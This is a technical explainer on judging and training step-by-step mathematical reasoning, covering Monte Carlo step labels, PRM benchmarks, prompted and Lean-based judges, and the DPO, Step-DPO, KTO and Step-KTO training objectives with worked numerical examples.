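The difference matters most for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. In the earlier example, a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. Almost any continuation from there gives 1/4, so the wrong step gets a soft label close to 1. In any such solution, the steps after the error are already one continuation that reaches the right answer. Monte Carlo labeling therefore tends to miss the same errors that an answer check misses.

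### How accurate are Monte Carlo labels?

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels on part of PRM800K. The two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the completions. That is poor, because calling every step correct would match about 73% of the labels in PRM800K as a whole, though the mix in their sample may be different. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71% when they had another model read the completions and discount any that reached the answer by correcting the step in question, so these corrections explain only some of the errors.

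Using a stronger model to complete the solutions doesn't solve the problem. Ding and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels from four models with the expert labels in ProcessBench. On problems that a model usually failed, its labels tended to place the first error too early, because the model couldn't reach the right answer even from correct steps. On problems that the more capable Qwen model usually solved, its labels often placed the error too late, because it could recover from the real mistake. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, general-purpose Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each agreed with people on 61% to 63% of steps.

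Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different judges, then tested how well each PRM found the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The F1 scores below combine accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, and a PRM that passes every step scores 0.

| Source of the training labels | Training samples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
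|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (public Math-Shepherd dataset) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations (their own dataset) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A prompted 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions with different labels. Monte Carlo labels did better on easy word problems but much worse on Olympiad problems. Human labels did best overall with the least data, even though PRM800K has no problems as hard as those in Omni-MATH.

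Zhang and colleagues then combined two judges, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the prompted model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the prompted model's labels. They also tried requiring more than one successful completion before calling a step correct, but the results got worse as they raised the requirement. A stricter rule rejects more wrong steps that completions repaired by luck, but also more correct steps on hard problems.

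### Do trained judges catch flawed correct solutions?

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the correct final answer but have an error in their steps. Zhang and colleagues report how often various PRMs located that error. Their averages give the 7 solutions from GSM8K the same weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so the table below shows counts calculated from their percentages.

| PRM | Source of its labels | Errors located, of 521 |
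|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | Sampled continuations | 19 (4%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | People | 174 (33%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Sampled continuations and a prompted model, where they agree | 290 (56%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | The same | 342 (66%) |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels found few errors overall, and even fewer in solutions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step. On MATH it located 19% of all errors but only 10% of those in these flawed correct solutions, and on Omni-MATH 4% and 1%. The PRM trained on human labels did about equally well on both groups (48% and 50% on MATH, 30% and 28% on Omni-MATH). So flawed correct solutions are harder to judge for a model that has learned to predict the answer, but not necessarily for other judges.

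Best-of-8 selection, a popular way of testing PRMs, hid this weakness. A model writes eight solutions, the PRM picks the one with the highest score, and a program checks its final answer. The PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' own Monte Carlo labels did best, averaging 65.9% correct, against 65.3% with labels from the prompted model and 64.9% with human labels. This order is the reverse of the one on ProcessBench. The test gives a PRM full credit for picking a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps, so it can penalise a PRM for rightly rejecting one. None of the three PRMs beat a majority vote over the eight answers, which got 66.2%.

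Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the public PRMs each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that tuning a PRM for best-of-*N* selection can produce one that mostly grades answers.

### Too much credit for plausible steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that good PRMs still pass many wrong steps on PRMBench, a benchmark with a label on every step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which appears in the table above, passed 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. The share of wrong steps passed, called the false-positive rate, was 79% for ReasonEval-7B, 49% for ThinkPRM-7B and 42% for GPT-4o. GenPRM-7B passed only 26% of wrong steps, but it also rejected almost half of the correct ones.

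Agrawal and colleagues blame unbalanced training data. About 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, since even a solution that goes wrong usually starts well, so a PRM can do well in training by favouring the label "correct". This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on their own labels rather than PRM800K. The lenient rule behind hard Monte Carlo labels could also bias a PRM towards "correct".

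PRISM, a proposed remedy, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, so that it learns to score the right one higher. Some of the wrong steps are taken from later in the same solution, so they may be true but come too early. Training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B this way reduced its false-positive rate from 69% to 47%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4% to 13%.

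They consider this a good trade, because false positives do more damage. Suppose a judge passes or fails whole solutions, and a program samples many solutions and picks one that passed. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are sound, α the share of unsound solutions that the judge passes, and β the share of sound ones that it fails. With enough samples, the chance that the chosen solution is sound approaches

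$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

If *p* is 0.3, α is 0.2 and β is 0, this comes to 0.68, and further sampling can't improve it. If α is 0, the result is 1 for any β below 1, so false negatives only make the program draw more samples. Agrawal and colleagues work out these two cases, but real judges make both kinds of mistake. With α at 0.2, raising β from 0 to 0.5 lowers the result from 0.68 to 0.52.

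False alarms also add up over a long solution. If a PRM passes 95.4% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it passes every step of a correct ten-step solution about 62% of the time. At PRISM's 87.3%, this falls to about 26%. Mistakes on steps of the same solution are probably not independent, so the real gap may be smaller, but it would still matter for a method that requires every step to pass.

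### Prompted models in 2026

Current frontier models judge hard proofs more accurately than these PRMs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1) to label steps and give an overall verdict. In one test, on human-graded proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, the four models' balanced accuracy was between 81% and 85%. (Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on sound and on unsound solutions, so guessing gives 50%.) A 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on PRM800K got 57%. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were fully correct.

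On ProcessBench, the three Claude models had F1 scores of about 85 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 80. Zhang and colleagues reported 88 for OpenAI's much older o1-mini in January 2025. The prompts differed, so the lower scores do not show that judges have got worse. They may mean that disagreement about what counts as an error now limits scores on this benchmark more than mathematical ability does.

### What happens when the judge knows the answer?

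Yeadon and colleagues tested whether giving a judge the correct answer improves its judgments, using 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that needed several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions with no planted errors.

Physicists read 174 of the solutions and looked for the first false step. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237. For 79% of the solutions that both groups covered, the physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but flawed reasoning.

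Eight models then judged the solutions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of them. Without the reference answer, the judges' balanced accuracy averaged 64%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 53%, close to chance, because it flagged nearly every solution. Claude Fable 5 did best at 84%, flagging 73% of the solutions with errors and only 4% of the sound ones. On average, the judges flagged a flawed solution and correctly named the faulty step just 26% of the time.

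When the prompt included the correct answer, average balanced accuracy rose to 80%. Judges found more errors, but nearly all the improvement was on solutions with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. Among solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to +3.0 for the change. Including the answer therefore gave no detectable help with these solutions, even though the prompt warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The interval is too wide to show that it did harm.

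The judges seem to have used the answer mainly to check the last line. A program that checked only the last line would have a balanced accuracy of 89% on these solutions, higher than the judges' average, even though it would miss all 24 solutions that have a correct answer but flawed reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues then tested seven of the judges more directly by giving them 82 solutions with wrong answers and telling them that each answer was correct. The share of solutions the judges flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had earlier found the exact faulty step without help. In 98 of those cases, the judge passed the solution after being told that the wrong answer was correct. Even a strong judge, Fable 5, went from flagging 83% of these solutions to 19%.

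The researchers also tried the reverse, pairing 50 sound solutions with a false "correct" answer, and the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the solution, even though the study's labels showed no error there.

The swapped answers are stronger evidence than the result on the 24 flawed correct solutions. That group is small, and the lead author had to settle 16 of its labels. Most of its errors also mattered little. In eight solutions, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were calculation mistakes that happened not to affect the result. Only two solutions had a failure in the argument for the answer. One of them addressed whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered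 "lowers", but its reason was that the *amplitude* falls. The frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass.

These results suggest a risk in using a prompted model to label training data. A judge given the correct answer will flag nearly every solution with a wrong final answer, but a simple answer check already does that. The correct answer doesn't help the judge with solutions that reach it through flawed steps, which is where step labels could add information. The labels can therefore become closer to outcome feedback while the judge's overall accuracy appears to improve. Mistakes in the reference answers make this worse. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 wrong or physically defective reference answers among the 99 questions they reviewed closely, and a judge that relies on such an answer is likely to pass a solution that makes the same mistake.

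Unlike a final answer, a full reference solution contains intermediate results, so it could help a judge spot a wrong step even when the last line is right. It could also lead the judge to reject a valid step because the reference used a different method, which is why Lightman and colleagues didn't show reference solutions to their labellers. Yeadon and colleagues tested only final answers as an aid, so their experiment doesn't show how well a judge would do with a full solution. The question matters for methods such as Step-KTO that train on a prompted model's verdicts.

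### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that tests proofs written in a formal language against fixed rules of logic, so fluent writing doesn't affect the result. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small core program rechecks every inference in a formal proof, no matter how a person or model came up with it. If Lean accepts a step, the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises, unless the core program has a bug or someone has added an unjustified assumption.

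This guarantee covers only the formal text, and a chain of thought is in ordinary language. Suppose someone translates "cross out the sixes, so 16/64 = 1/4" into the formal claim 16/64 = 1/4. Lean can prove that claim by ordinary arithmetic, so the bad step passes. To expose the mistake, the translation has to include the model's rule that crossing out a shared digit preserves the value of a fraction. Lean could not accept a proof of that rule, since it fails for 26/64, which does not equal 2/4. The translator therefore has to judge what the step was supposed to mean.

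Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that translating an existing informal proof takes expert-level effort. They avoid this by having Claude models write each step twice, once in prose and once in Lean, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. Lean then checks the formal steps in order, and the first step that fails counts as incorrect, along with every later step. A second model call checks that the prose and the formal proof say the same thing, and can make one attempt to fix a purely syntactic failure.

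About 17,800 theorems yielded 10,634 labelled proofs, containing 152,005 steps, with no human labelling. Nearly all the theorems came from collections that already stated them in Lean. The method therefore avoids the work of translation only when a formal statement exists and the model writes both the prose and formal versions. It doesn't directly label a chain of thought that another model has already written in prose.

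When Lean rejects a step, the formal text has failed, but the mathematics may still be correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of 52 proofs that the method had labelled correct and found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Many of those failures involved technical problems such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction, so the researchers removed all proofs whose first failure was of this type. Even in the two largest categories they kept, Opus 5 considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. No person checked these verdicts, but they suggest that Lean-based labels err mostly by being too harsh, whereas most of the PRMs Agrawal and colleagues tested were too lenient.

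Proof checkers were still an unusual source of step labels for ordinary prose in October 2026. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues believe they are the first to use Lean to label the steps of natural-language proofs on a large scale. They list a few earlier systems: Safe uses Lean to check the steps of a finished solution, LeanTutor uses it to give students feedback on their proofs, and FoVer trains PRMs on formal reasoning labelled by checkers other than Lean.

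This method uses Lean only to make the training data, and the resulting judge reads prose. With the same starting model and number of training updates, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the Lean-based labels beat one trained on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks. On the Olympiad-level proofs, for example, its balanced accuracy was 66% against 57%. The judge trained on human labels did better on ProcessBench, by 83 to 75. ProcessBench's solutions are closer to those in PRM800K. Lean is also stricter than ProcessBench's annotators about missing justifications, because it rejects any step whose formal proof is incomplete.

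## How does a yes-or-no verdict on a step train a model?

A training method turns a judge's verdict on a step into a change in the policy's probabilities. Some methods pair a good step with a bad one and train the policy to prefer the good one. Step-KTO instead trains on each labelled step by itself. The pair methods are older, and Step-KTO's formulas are easier to understand once you have seen theirs.

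### Pairs of solutions

Most of the pair methods extend direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a common training goal: make the average reward *R*(*x*, *y*) of the policy's texts as high as possible, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The positive number β sets the cost of drifting. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form,

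$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the reward of a text equals β times its log-ratio under the best policy, plus a term that is the same for every solution to the same problem.

DPO combines this with a standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If a judge compares two solutions, the probability of preferring *y<sub>w</sub>* to *y<sub>l</sub>* is σ(*R*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *R*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*)). Here σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at *t* = 0. The term with *Z*(*x*) cancels in the subtraction, so only the log-ratios remain. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising

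$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In the earlier example, the reference model simplifies 16/64 by dividing or by crossing out the sixes, each with probability 0.5. Suppose dividing is the preferred step in a pair, and β is 0.1. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss pushes the log-probability of dividing up and that of crossing out down, each with strength 0.05, where strength is the rate at which the loss falls as the log-probability moves. Once the policy divides nine times in ten, the strength is still about 0.045. The push weakens as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly, but slowly, because β is small.

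In mathematics, a program can build such pairs from final answers alone, by preferring a solution with the right answer to one with a wrong answer. A solution that crosses out the sixes would then be preferred. Another problem, according to *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), is that DPO rejects wrong solutions whole, even though most of them start well and go wrong somewhere in the middle.

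The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the text before it, so the log-ratio of the solution is the sum of the log-ratios of its steps. If a wrong solution contains three valid steps before its first mistake, DPO pushes down the probabilities of all three along with that of the mistake. The exception is any opening steps that match word for word in both solutions, because their log-ratios cancel when DPO subtracts one solution's log-ratio from the other's.

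### Pairs of steps

Step-DPO compares only the first wrong step with a correct replacement. Let *s<sub>h</sub>* be step number *h* and *s*<sub>&lt;*h*</sub> the steps before it. The log-ratio of a single step is

$$r_\theta(x,s_h)=\log\pi_\theta(s_h\mid x,s_{<h})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_h\mid x,s_{<h}),$$

and the Step-DPO loss is the DPO loss with two candidate steps in place of two solutions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r_\theta(x,s_{\text{win}})-\beta\, r_\theta(x,s_{\text{lose}})\big)\big].$$

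Both candidates continue the same valid opening, so the loss leaves the opening alone. Lai and colleagues collect their pairs in three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and a program keeps the solutions with a wrong final answer.
2. A person or GPT-4 reads each of these solutions up to its first wrong step, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The model restarts several times from the valid steps before the error. A program keeps the continuations that reach the right answer, and the first step of one of them becomes the preferred step.

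One of their problems is to find the smallest positive whole number *x* for which *x* + 4609 leaves a remainder of 2104 when divided by 12. The model correctly finds that *x* must have the same remainder as 2104 − 4609 = −2505. It then adds 12 × 210 but gets 30 instead of 15, which leads to the wrong answer, 6. In the preferred step, the model divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to reach the right answer, 3.

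The rejected step used a valid method. Since 12 × 210 is 2520, the sum should have been 15, which also leads to 3. Only the addition was wrong, but the two steps also differ in method, and the loss cannot separate the two differences. Training on this pair may therefore teach the model to avoid adding multiples of 12, as well as to avoid the addition error. This side effect should average out over many pairs, and Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000.

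Step-DPO has the model write its own replacement steps because text from elsewhere can be very improbable under the reference model, and the model being trained then has trouble learning it. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 54.8% to 55.1% on MATH with replacements written by GPT-4, and to 55.8% with its own. The gap between the two results is about 35 of the 5,000 test problems, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it.

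The preferred step can still be wrong, because Stage 3 accepts a step when a continuation from it reaches the right answer. Hard Monte Carlo labels use the same test. Lai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having a person or GPT-4 filter out the wrong steps.

Step-DPO's first stage matters more for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, because it discards all solutions with right answers. For example, a model that crosses out the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct, so nobody looks for the wrong step. Step-DPO can discourage this rule only on problems where it gives a wrong answer, such as 26/64.

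Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, instead criticize Step-DPO for ignoring every step except the first wrong one and for depending on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a PRM without human labels and use its scores to weight all the steps in a chain.

### Other ways to find pairs

In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) avoid step judges by making the model produce errors on purpose. They take a solution with the right answer, cut it off after a random step, and have the model continue at a higher sampling temperature, which makes its output more random. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step up to 1.4, because a sudden jump to a high temperature produced garbled text. They repeat this until a continuation reaches a wrong answer, then train the model to prefer the original ending to the new one. The loss covers only the text after the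 cut, although the error may come several steps later. They mix these pairs with ordinary whole-solution pairs. Their method assumes that solutions with right answers have valid steps. In a sample of 87 such solutions to problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, they found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. But the assumption would often fail on Omni-MATH, where ProcessBench's annotators found a wrong step in about half of the solutions with right answers.

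Another common approach is tree search, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). A program tries several next steps at each point, estimates how good each one is, and pairs a high-scoring step with a low-scoring one. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the search and has the model being trained judge its own steps. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them two at a time. The candidate with the most wins becomes the preferred step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The model then continues from the preferred step. If all six tie, it goes back one step. After training on these pairs, the new model repeats the process on more problems.

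The model must first learn to judge steps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, used it to select good and bad steps, and had OpenAI's o1 write a comparison of each pair. They kept a comparison only if o1 agreed with the PRM and gave the same verdict with the two steps in reverse order. So the "self-rewarding" model starts from the judgments of people and a stronger model. Its later comparisons only rank candidates against each other, so if all six contain errors, the least bad one still becomes the preferred step, and no check of the final answer corrects this.

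### Single labels: KTO

KTO needs no pairs. Its name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people value uncertain gains and losses. In their prospect theory, people judge an outcome *z* by comparing it with a reference point *z*<sub>0</sub>, such as the money they already have. In 1992 they proposed this formula for its subjective value:

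$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z\ge z_0\\[2pt] -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z<z_0.\end{cases}$$

The median values in their experiments were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. An α below 1 means each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and a λ above 1 means a loss matters more than an equal gain. By this formula, winning $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 about −129.

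Ethayarajh and colleagues apply this idea to texts. The log-ratio takes the place of the money, and the logistic function replaces the powers, which made training numerically unstable. A labelled text has the value

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

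and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],$$

where λ<sub>*y*</sub> is λ<sub>*D*</sub> or λ<sub>*U*</sub>, depending on the label. The loss falls when desirable texts become more probable, relative to the reference model, and when undesirable texts become less so.

The reference point *z*<sub>0</sub> is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Computing it properly would require many new samples from the policy. Instead, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each solution in a training batch with a different problem from that batch, average the log-ratios of these mismatched texts, and replace a negative average with zero. If training makes the policy more likely to write anything that looks like a mathematics solution, the log-ratios of both the good solutions and the mismatched texts rise. The difference between them stays about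 the same, so KTO's loss barely changes.

Training doesn't try to change *z*<sub>0</sub> itself. The reference point only affects where a text sits on the logistic curve, and so how hard the loss pushes on it. For either label, the strength of the push is

$$\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big),\qquad u=\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0),$$

upwards for a desirable text and downwards for an undesirable one. The push is strongest when the log-ratio equals the reference point, and fades in both directions. With β = 0.1, it falls to a tenth of its maximum when the log-ratio is about 36 away from the reference point.

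Ethayarajh and colleagues see this fading as protection against wrong labels. If the policy has made a text labeled good far less probable, the label may be wrong, and under KTO it has little effect on training. They also note a drawback, that correct examples that are hard to learn may have little effect too. The protection is absent at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and every label has its full effect.

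The weights λ<sub>*D*</sub> and λ<sub>*U*</sub> take the place of Kahneman and Tversky's λ, but KTO sets both to 1 by default, which removes the loss aversion. When the data contains *n<sub>D</sub>* desirable and *n<sub>U</sub>* undesirable items, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights for which

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}.$$

KTO's recommended weighting compensates for unequal numbers of good and bad examples and gives the good ones as much total weight as the bad ones or somewhat more, which is the opposite of loss aversion. "Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" suggests giving the bad examples more weight where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as with toxic language. Training a model to avoid invalid steps could be another such case. KTO therefore borrows prospect theory's reference point and its weakening response to large gains and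 losses, but not, by default, its loss aversion.

Both features seem to help. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K. It scored 49.5% without the reference point, and 42.5% with a loss that keeps making large updates for desirable texts of very low probability. DPO scored 40.0% when trained on the same data in pairs. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one text from each pair, KTO still scored 50.0%, so its advantage did not depend on having both texts. These scores measure final answers after training on general-purpose preferences, not the quality of the steps. *MR-Align* (2025), a later method for making reasoning models more factual, also uses KTO, and describes KTO's separate handling of good and bad items as robust to unequal numbers of them.

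### From solutions to steps: Step-KTO

Lin and colleagues apply the KTO formula twice, once to the whole solution and once to each step. A solution is "desirable" if its final answer matches the reference answer, and a step is "desirable" if the step judge's verdict is positive.

The step part uses the same single-step log-ratio *r*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*, *s<sub>h</sub>*) as Step-DPO. It needs its own reference point, because a step is much shorter than a solution and its log-ratio is usually smaller. Lin and colleagues define this as the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for a step *s*′<sub>*h*</sub> given the steps before it:

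$$z_0^{\text{step}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(s'_h\mid x,s'_{<h})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s'_h\mid x,s'_{<h})\big).$$

The value of a step then has the same form as the value of a solution:

$$v^{\text{step}}(x,s_h)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D^{\text{step}}\,\sigma\big(\beta_{\text{step}}(r_\theta(x,s_h)-z_0^{\text{step}})\big) & \text{if the verdict is positive}\\[2pt] \lambda_U^{\text{step}}\,\sigma\big(\beta_{\text{step}}(z_0^{\text{step}}-r_\theta(x,s_h))\big) & \text{if it is negative.}\end{cases}$$

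The step loss is the average shortfall from the maximum value, and the full objective adds it to the answer loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y^{\text{step}}-v^{\text{step}}(x,s_h)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-KTO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}.$$

A negative verdict lowers the probability of the step given the text before it, and has no direct effect on the steps before or after it. This fits a judge that considers each step separately. In the 16/64 example, the judge can reject line 1, the crossing-out, and approve line 2, and the loss will make line 1 less likely and line 2 more likely. Within a step, however, the loss pushes every token equally, so when a step is rejected for one wrong number, its valid words become less likely too, just as DPO makes the valid steps in a rejected solution less likely.

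Lin and colleagues describe their value function as loss-averse, like a person's. They don't report its weights, and if the weights are equal, as in KTO's default, it isn't loss-averse. They also don't explain how they estimate the reference point for steps.

### The training loop

Step-KTO training proceeds in rounds. The starting models were versions of Meta's Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the problems came from NuminaMath, a large collection that ranges from elementary to competition level. In each round:

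1. The current model writes eight solutions to each problem, at temperature 0.7.
2. A program checks the final answers. If all eight are right, it drops the problem for this round. If none is right, it adds the reference solution as a good example.
3. The program randomly selects at most two right and two wrong solutions per problem. KTO doesn't require equal numbers, but Lin and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with pair methods.
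4. A prompted model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gives a verdict on each step of the selected solutions except the last, which contains the answer.
5. Training on these labels produces the next model, which starts the next round.

The 8-billion-parameter model went through three rounds of training, and the larger models went through one. In each round, the model learned only from solutions that the previous model had written.

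The second stage limits Step-KTO's ability to correct flawed solutions that reach the right answer. If a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes in all eight attempts, it gets 1/4 every time, so the program drops the problem before the step judge can check the reasoning. Lin and colleagues do this to concentrate on problems where the model can still improve, but they measure improvement here by the final answer. Answer-only reinforcement learning also misses these flaws, but missing them is less excusable in a method that has a step judge available.

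The judge's prompt contains the problem, the solution split into steps, and a field marked as the correct solution. In the formulas, this field is the full reference solution with its working. But the prompt template fills it from a variable called "answer" and elsewhere refers to the "correct answer" as the judge's reference, so it is not entirely clear whether the judge sees the working. The difference matters because Yeadon and colleagues found that a bare final answer gave judges no detectable help with flawed correct solutions. For each step, the judge writes a short comment and then "positive" or "negative". The comments are limited to 200 words in total, or about 20 words per step for a ten-step solution.

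The prompt also tells the judge to give a negative verdict only to steps that are "clearly incorrect and prevent the solution from progressing", so a step has to meet both conditions. Crossing out the sixes is clearly incorrect, but it doesn't prevent the solution from progressing, since it leads straight to the right answer. A judge that followed the instruction exactly would approve that step, along with almost any other wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer. In practice the judge may be stricter than its instructions, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often it marked down steps in solutions with right answers.

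This rule differs from ordinary error-finding. In one example printed by Lin and colleagues, a trained model lists 121 among the perfect squares up to 120, then removes it in the next sentence. A second judge, which they use to measure errors after training, counts the step as wrong. Under the training prompt's rule, the step should pass because the mistake did no damage.

### What the first update does to a bad step

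Suppose a solution has the right final answer and ten judged steps, and the judge marks nine steps positive and catches the one bad step, marking it negative. We can apply the formulas with all the weights set to 1 and β set to 0.1 for both parts, the value that Lin and colleagues report.

At the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical. Every log-ratio is zero, and so are both reference points. The logistic function equals 0.5 at zero, so each term pushes with strength

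$$0.1\times0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.025.$$

The answer term pushes up the log-probability of the whole solution, which is the sum of the steps' log-probabilities, so every step gets a push of +0.025, including the bad one. The step terms push the nine good steps up and the bad step down.

The total push on a bad step depends on whether training adds or averages the step losses. If it adds the ten losses for a solution, the bad step's own term contributes −0.025, which cancels the +0.025 from the answer. If it averages them, that term contributes only −0.0025, so the bad step still gets a push of +0.0225. The table gives the total push on a step in each case, including for solutions with a wrong answer.

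| Final answer | Verdict on the step | KTO (answer only) | Step-KTO, step losses summed | Step-KTO, averaged over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Positive | +0.025 | +0.050 | +0.0275 |
| Right | Negative | +0.025 | 0 | +0.0225 |
| Wrong | Positive | −0.025 | 0 | −0.0225 |
| Wrong | Negative | −0.025 | −0.050 | −0.0275 |

In the summed version, a verdict counts as much as the answer, so good steps in a failed solution are not penalized and bad steps in a successful one are not rewarded. In the averaged version, the answer outweighs the verdict, and the bad step in a successful solution gets about 80% as much reinforcement as the good ones.

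Neither the main text nor the appendices of the January 2025 paper specify which version Lin and colleagues used. The paper's formulas average the answer loss over solutions and the step loss over steps. Taken literally, that is the averaged version, but a program could still sum the losses within each solution.

If nine in ten steps in the data are positive, KTO's rule for unequal numbers of positive and negative examples would give each negative step six to nine times the weight of a positive one. In the averaged version, the downward push on the bad step would then be between 0.015 and 0.0225, which is close to the answer term's 0.025 but not enough to cancel it.

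A step that gets a positive push can still become less likely if a better alternative gets a larger one, because the probabilities of all possible next steps must add up to 1. Suppose that some attempts at 16/64 fail, so the problem stays in the data, and that one of the two successful solutions selected divides by 16 while the other crosses out the sixes. KTO alone pushes both methods up equally. Summed Step-KTO pushes the valid method, dividing, up by 0.05 more than crossing out, and averaged Step-KTO by only 0.005 more.

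The exact cancellation in the summed version lasts only for the first update. A solution's log-ratio is the sum of its steps' log-ratios, so it moves away from zero faster than theirs do, and the answer term weakens sooner. Suppose that after some training each of the ten steps has a log-ratio of 2, which makes about 20 for the solution, and that both reference points are still close to zero. The answer term's push has then dropped to about 0.0105, while a single step term's push is still about 0.0248. The bad step now gets a net downward push of about 0.014 in the summed version, but still gets a net upward push of about 0.008 in the averaged version.

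So the same verdicts could either discourage flawed steps or barely affect them, depending on an implementation detail. To reproduce Step-KTO or explain its results, a reader would need to know which implementation it used.

### What pairs and single labels cost

A pair method must produce an alternative to each bad step. In Step-DPO, the model restarts from the valid steps until a continuation reaches the right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, one pair takes 1/*q* attempts on average, which is two if *q* is 0.5 and twenty if *q* is 0.05. Step-KTO needs no further samples once the model has written its eight solutions, and one call to the judge labels nearly every step of a solution.

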